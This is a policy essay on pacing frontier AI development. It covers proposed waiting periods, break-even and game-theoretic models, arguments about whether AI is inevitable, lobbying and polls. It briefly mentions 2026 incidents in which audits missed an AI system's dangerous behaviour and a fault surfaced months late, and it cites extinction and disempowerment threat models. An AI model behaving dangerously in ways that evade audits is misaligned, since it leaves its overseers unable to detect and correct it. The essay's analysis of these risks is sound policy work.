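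This answers the objection that safety requires less technology, but it works best where a technology clearly favours the defender, as air filters do. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps both sides, and the attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Better filters and software would also offer limited protection against a superintelligence that could invent new forms of attack. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that defence might not be ready in time and suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years in an emergency. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, and the system would authorise either all of them or none, so that nobody could exempt a favoured company.

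In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* identifies three claims behind the letter: that the leading companies are close to fully automating their research, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. A person can support building that option without wanting to use it yet.

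Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

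A 60-day wait for each new generation of models would delay superintelligence by more than 60 days, but by less than the sum of the waits. Researchers can keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. If we count only people alive today and assume that AI would prevent every death, a 126-day delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.26 percentage points to break even, and a 37-day delay by less than 0.08 points.

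Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) ridicules the 14-day promise by comparing AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but only slows down slightly. His comparison is fair if the edge is close and the driver can't see it. Amodei thinks developers can learn to recognize the danger as they go. The incidents of 2026 give some support to both men, because Anthropic learned from its failures but found them months late.

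Other proposals would provide more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they use their computing power and independent auditors to check the figures. Companies would then move most of that power from research on more capable models to serving customers and working on safety, which might give customers more AI in the short run. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on research into more capable models from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. They consider a year too short to solve the problem and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

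Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that a country that halts might later have to resume from a worse position. He prefers to vary the speed according to how well institutions are coping, but says people have not yet agreed on what pacing would mean in practice.

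### When a short wait saves time

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, gives accelerationists a reason to support pacing on their own terms: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if a disaster short of extinction provoked a backlash that delayed AI's benefits for much longer than a precaution would have.

Let w be the time that a wait costs, B the length of the delay after a disaster, p the chance of a disaster without the wait, and f the share of disasters that the wait would prevent. Waiting saves time on average when:

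p × f × B > w

Suppose waiting delays AI by 126 days, as in Gould and Bostock's model, and a disaster would set it back five years, or 1,826 days. If waiting would certainly prevent the disaster, it shortens the average delay when the chance of disaster is above 6.9%. If waiting would prevent only half of such disasters, the chance must be above 13.8%. In that second case, with a 20% chance of disaster, going straight ahead would delay AI by 365 days on average. Waiting would delay it by 126 days plus half of the 365, or about 309 days, so the benefits would arrive about eight weeks sooner.

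The table gives the break-even chance of disaster for other cases, assuming that the wait prevents half of them.

| Length of the backlash | Wait costs 37 days | Wait costs 126 days | Wait costs 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 12% | 41% | Never breaks even |
| 5 years | 4% | 14% | 40% |
| 10 years | 2% | 7% | 20% |
| 30 years | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7% |

Past backlashes against technologies have led to both temporary pauses and shutdowns lasting decades. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people, and then let it fly again. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy has had no working nuclear plants since 1990.

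An accelerationist can object that a backlash in one country would not stop the others. France, for example, kept its reactors after Chernobyl. If a disaster only halved the speed of AI progress for five years, it would delay progress by two and a half years, and the break-even chance for a 126-day wait would double to 28%. But the calculation includes only lost time, so someone who also counts the disaster's victims should accept the wait at a lower probability.

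The hardest number to estimate is f, the share of disasters that a wait would prevent. Sixty days of testing will achieve little if the tests miss the dangerous behaviour, as Anthropic's audits did, or if a fault takes seven months to surface, as the one from January did. Anthropic says its new real-time monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the 2026 incidents. If they can also catch new kinds of failure, a wait of 60 days may prevent a good share of disasters. Otherwise, an accelerationist has little reason to accept the wait, and someone worried about extinction has reason to want a much longer one.

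## How belief in inevitability shapes companies and policy

A company deciding whether to hold back a stronger model has to guess what its rivals will do. If its managers think the others will go ahead anyway, waiting looks like giving up a lead for nothing. A widespread belief that nobody can stop AI development can therefore help keep it going.

### How a forecast can come true because people believe it

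Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to wait or race. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both wait. If A expects B to wait, it prefers to wait, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to race, it prefers to race, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to leave and chase a hare.

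Let q be the probability A assigns to B racing. Waiting is worth 4 × (1 − q) to A on average, and racing is worth 3 × (1 − q) + 2 × q, so waiting is better when q is below one third. If both companies put the chance at 20%, both wait. If a respected forecaster persuades them that it is 50%, both race, and the forecaster seems to have been right. A forecast of restraint would also have come true if they had believed it.

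Restraint is harder with more companies. Suppose that each rival is 90% likely to wait, independently of the others, and that a single racer removes the benefit of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that all rivals wait is at least two thirds. That chance is 73% with three rivals but 66% with four, so adding a fourth rival leads a company that would have waited to race.

Beliefs matter here only because neither company wants to race alone. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would race whatever it expected the other to do, even though both would be better off waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the companies could not solve it by reassuring each other. They would need an agreement that punished whoever broke it. A manager who thinks a hurried launch could kill everyone does not want to race alone, but one who expects to win a safe monopoly faces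 the prisoner's dilemma.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds an early version of this reasoning in a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author. Vinge expected people to stop at nothing to build superintelligence first, because the winner would gain so much. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

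They argue for this conclusion but do not measure what developers believed or how those beliefs affected them. Belief also cannot make an unworkable machine work. AI companies have customers who pay for better models, so many would keep improving them even if nobody had ever called AGI inevitable.

### The assumptions behind the forecast

Fisher and Severini divide people who debate AI's future into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it. Some transformationalists are certain of this change, while others think it is likely. Some sceptics make long-range forecasts of slower change, while others think such forecasts are worthless.

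In their view, these people disagree mainly about three questions that technical knowledge cannot settle. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognise it. The second is how far back in history forecasters should look. The third is whether new ideas will outpace new obstacles. If they do, each invention makes the next one easier and progress accelerates, but if obstacles multiply faster, progress slows.

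Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a society would need 16 times as much research effort after 52 years to keep up the same pace of progress. Accelerationists can answer that AI will supply the extra researchers, but that assumes AI can do the work, which is part of what their forecast is meant to show.

Forecasts based on historical curves have a poor record, whether they predict continued acceleration or a levelling off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans and machines to merge in the mid-2040s, draws an exponential curve that begins with the Big Bang. His critic Theodore Modis prefers S-curves, which level off. Modis used one to predict that internet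 use would stabilise at around 72%, but it has reached about 92% in the United States.

Surveys of experts can have the same assumptions built in, even though they look more scientific. Bostrom relied on surveys in *Superintelligence*. Fisher and Severini note that one of them had a response rate of 31%, and that about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences run by the polls' organisers. Researchers who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to attend and to reply.

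Some of the sceptical arguments in the paper, from January 2025, are now out of date. For example, Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI trained on human behaviour will not do better than humans where nobody can specify the desired outcome. That may still hold for management or design, but AI systems have since solved famous mathematical problems that nobody had been able to solve, so learning from people does not limit a system to their level in every field. These results are good evidence that very capable AI is feasible. The claim that it is inevitable also requires that governments could not stop or slow it, and the results are much weaker evidence for that.

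### Three manifestos with one way out each

Belief in a fixed future can also narrow the options that governments consider. *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares Andreessen's manifesto with two other texts. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, and the other is by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI does now. The paper examines what future each text describes, whose interests and values it favours, what role it gives to science and technology, and how far it presents the future as something people can change.

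| Text | What happens if people ignore its advice | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's *The Problem* | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | Agree on an international "off switch" |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Fear and regulation cause stagnation | Free the markets and build faster |
| DAIR's research philosophy | AI entrenches existing inequality | Let affected communities shape or refuse AI |

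Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three texts deterministic because each treats the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy, but this stretches the word. A doctor who warns that an untreated infection will be fatal is not denying that the patient has a choice, and Andreessen even closes by calling the future open. The comparison does show that each text offers only one remedy. A government that accepts it may never consider more modest measures, such as monitoring AI products after release and changing the rules as problems appear.

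The paper then looks for similar assumptions in policy. A 2023 order by President Biden used the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models needed oversight. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this assumes that more computation means more danger. They also cite Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. But Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and three texts are too few to represent three movements.

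### Blame and business

Drago's charge is moral as well as historical. He thinks technological predestination appeals to believers because it leaves them "blameless". This does not quite fit Barnett and colleagues, who need no excuse because they say people should be glad about full automation. It better fits someone who expects automation to do great harm but takes a job speeding it up because somebody else would do the work anyway.

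The excuse that someone else would do it anyway has some force, because a person who is easily replaced makes little difference to what happens. But taking part can still be wrong, just as someone who joins a crowd looting a shop is a thief even if the others would have emptied the shelves without them.

Kulveit calls the Mechanize essay an example of clever people doing evil things while their minds supply reasons why they are the heroes. Critics can also point to a commercial motive, since the essay ends with a hiring notice. Drago thinks Mechanize needs recruits to believe in inevitability because good AI researchers are so scarce. He says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another half a billion.

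Barnett was defending the moral value of AI successors before he helped to found Mechanize, which counts against the idea that the business produced the belief. He may have helped to start the company because of what he believed. Drago also mocks determinists who campaign. He compares them with Karl Marx, who wrote a pamphlet to stir up a revolution he considered certain, and John Calvin, who preached to people whose fate he thought God had already decided. But campaigning need not contradict determinism. By Chrysippus's reasoning about fate, a revolution could be certain partly because people will write pamphlets for it.

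Accelerationists also accuse their opponents of self-interest. In a 2023 essay that Fisher and Severini quote, Andreessen wrote that some people warning about AI were "self-interested opportunists", chief executives who would profit if regulation shut out new competitors. His charge and Kulveit's together cover nearly everyone in the debate, but having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false.

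A speaker's motive affects how much to trust their word. Suppose a company selling AI would call AI inevitable 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. A listener who began at 50% should move only to 51% after hearing the claim. If a neutral expert would say it 80% of the time when true and 20% when false, the same listener should move to 80%. But this calculation applies only to claims made without evidence. Anyone can check the history of the telephone patents, including the date on which Bell's lawyer filed, whatever Barnett's interest in the outcome. His conclusion should be judged by whether that history supports it.

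### The comparison with religious prophecy

Critics often describe belief in AI's coming as a religion, and Thelot (2026) makes the comparison in detail in *The AI Apocalypse*. Thelot writes that stories about the end of the world tend to have six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, superintelligence is the threat, the researchers who align it are the saviours, and the paradise is an age of abundance in which minds live on in computers.

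The resemblance is real, but few people believe every part of the story. Thelot takes the prophecy and paradise largely from optimists and the threat from people who fear extinction. Andreessen, for example, rejects the threat, and Land promises no paradise.

Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", but this does not follow. One of Thelot's examples of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment. An astronomer's warning would fit the pattern whether or not an asteroid was coming, so the only way to find out would be to check the orbit.

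Failed prophecies are slightly better evidence. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, which suggests that people are too ready to expect the end and is a good reason to distrust confident dates. However, most of those predictions came from religious traditions and were not based on measurements, and nobody would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true.

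The comparison to religion works best against people who say the universe has a purpose. Kurzweil has called the merger of humans and machines our "destiny", and when asked in a documentary whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Verdon similarly refers to the "will of the universe", an idea that physics does not support. But the flaw in these claims is the lack of evidence, which would be just as serious if they didn't resemble religious teachings.

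### The TESCREAL thesis

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the desire for AGI to a family of ideas they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Between them, these movements favour enhancing human beings, settling space, creating new kinds of mind and giving great weight to the distant future. According to DAIR's summary of the thesis, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the values behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, discriminatory attitudes remain common in the movement, and developers use talk of "safety" to escape accountability.

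Torres extends the idea to effective accelerationism in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put accelerationists about an inch from the longtermists who fear AI, and both about three feet from researchers who study its present harms. Torres calls the disagreement between accelerationists and longtermists a "family dispute", since both want a vast civilisation in space and neither insists on keeping human biology. Truthdig reports that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList", so he seems to have enjoyed the label.

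In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan accepts that the two groups share premises. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. But Brennan compares the groups to Democrats and Republicans. A medieval peasant would be struck by how much the two parties agree on, such as voting and free speech, but they are still different parties. Many effective altruists also worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

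The small gap between Yudkowsky and Andreessen on Torres's map is what matters for policy, because Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen wants it to go faster. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, which puts Torres much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on what to do next.

The eugenic origins of these ideas do not show that they are wrong. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Verdon and Bayeslord borrowed, was a committed eugenicist, but his theorem is sound, and the accelerationists' use of it fails for other reasons. Investigators can still use those origins to decide what to check for, such as whether an AI system treats disabled people or ethnic minorities unfairly. Tests of the system can show such unfairness, which would need correcting whatever its designers had read.

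Brennan also answers the charge of religion by pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. But Brennan ends the essay by tracing Torres's criticism to a complete rejection of technological progress, a mistake similar to the one in the TESCREAL thesis. Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation, and Brennan is right to ask what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. But a person could hold that extreme view and still be right about how AI companies use the word "safety".

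### Money and motives in Washington

Donors on both sides of the debate over AI regulation spend millions of dollars on politics, which suggests they think laws can affect how AI develops. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours safeguards.

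By then several laboratories had unexpectedly begun calling for restraint, and in the autumn they did so more forcefully. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits on the same day. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes VandeHei and Allen's explanation that the builders do not trust themselves, "or each other", in an unregulated race. It adds that the companies may want to block new competitors.

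A company in the stag hunt would ask for a rule that binds everyone, because it wants to wait only if the others do too. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers might make the same request, so the details of the rule are better evidence of motive than the request itself.

VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. In September he had told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Around the same time, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated", though even if it was, that would not show whether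 the danger is real.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) also reports a more practical objection from Sacks, to a draft bill that he says Anthropic wrote. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, and Sacks expects this to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. He is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years. If complying with the law cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million.

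Congress could deal with this by raising the threshold over time or exempting small companies. Other parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the charge well. A waiting period for models much stronger than their predecessors would mostly hold back the leaders, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up.

Sacks suggests instead that worried companies slow down on their own. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, to a system of government approval. In the stag hunt, a company does worst if it slows down alone, although one with a long lead could wait briefly and stay ahead. Liability works well for ordinary harm but poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk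 of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $1 billion.

Suspicion of AI companies crosses party lines. In the conservative Washington Examiner, Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business does not need to capture these regulations because it created them. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) also distrusts the companies, but wants better regulation rather than none. His column, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

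The industry's warnings have so far achieved little in Washington. In September, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the warnings were meeting stubborn political resistance. By October, politicians had come to see the AI leaders as a serious liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside his own company.

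Some of Anthropic's critics think it is too reckless. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. The organisers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The stag hunt predicts that a company will drop such a promise once it expects its rivals to race. Anthropic's decision shows that companies may not keep voluntary promises under competition, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's warnings are insincere. The accelerationists who signed may not want any company to pause, so the statement is weak evidence that the signers agree on policy.

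### What the public wants

A poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast and 8% think it is developing too slowly. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that the centre interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% think AI is developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. If about 850 of the respondents were Republicans, the Republican margin of error would be around 4.6 points, so the Republican majority is less certain than the national one.

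These figures don't show that most Americans would support a pause. The question didn't mention the possible downsides of slower progress, such as delayed medical treatments, and the interviews took place during a month of alarming news about AI. A poll also can't establish whether AI is moving too fast.

Polling suggests that politicians could slow AI down without defying the public. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider keeping AI under human control a highly important aim for AI policy, while slightly fewer than half say the same of competing with China. In the same poll, 23% preferred the Democrats on AI, 21% preferred the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.
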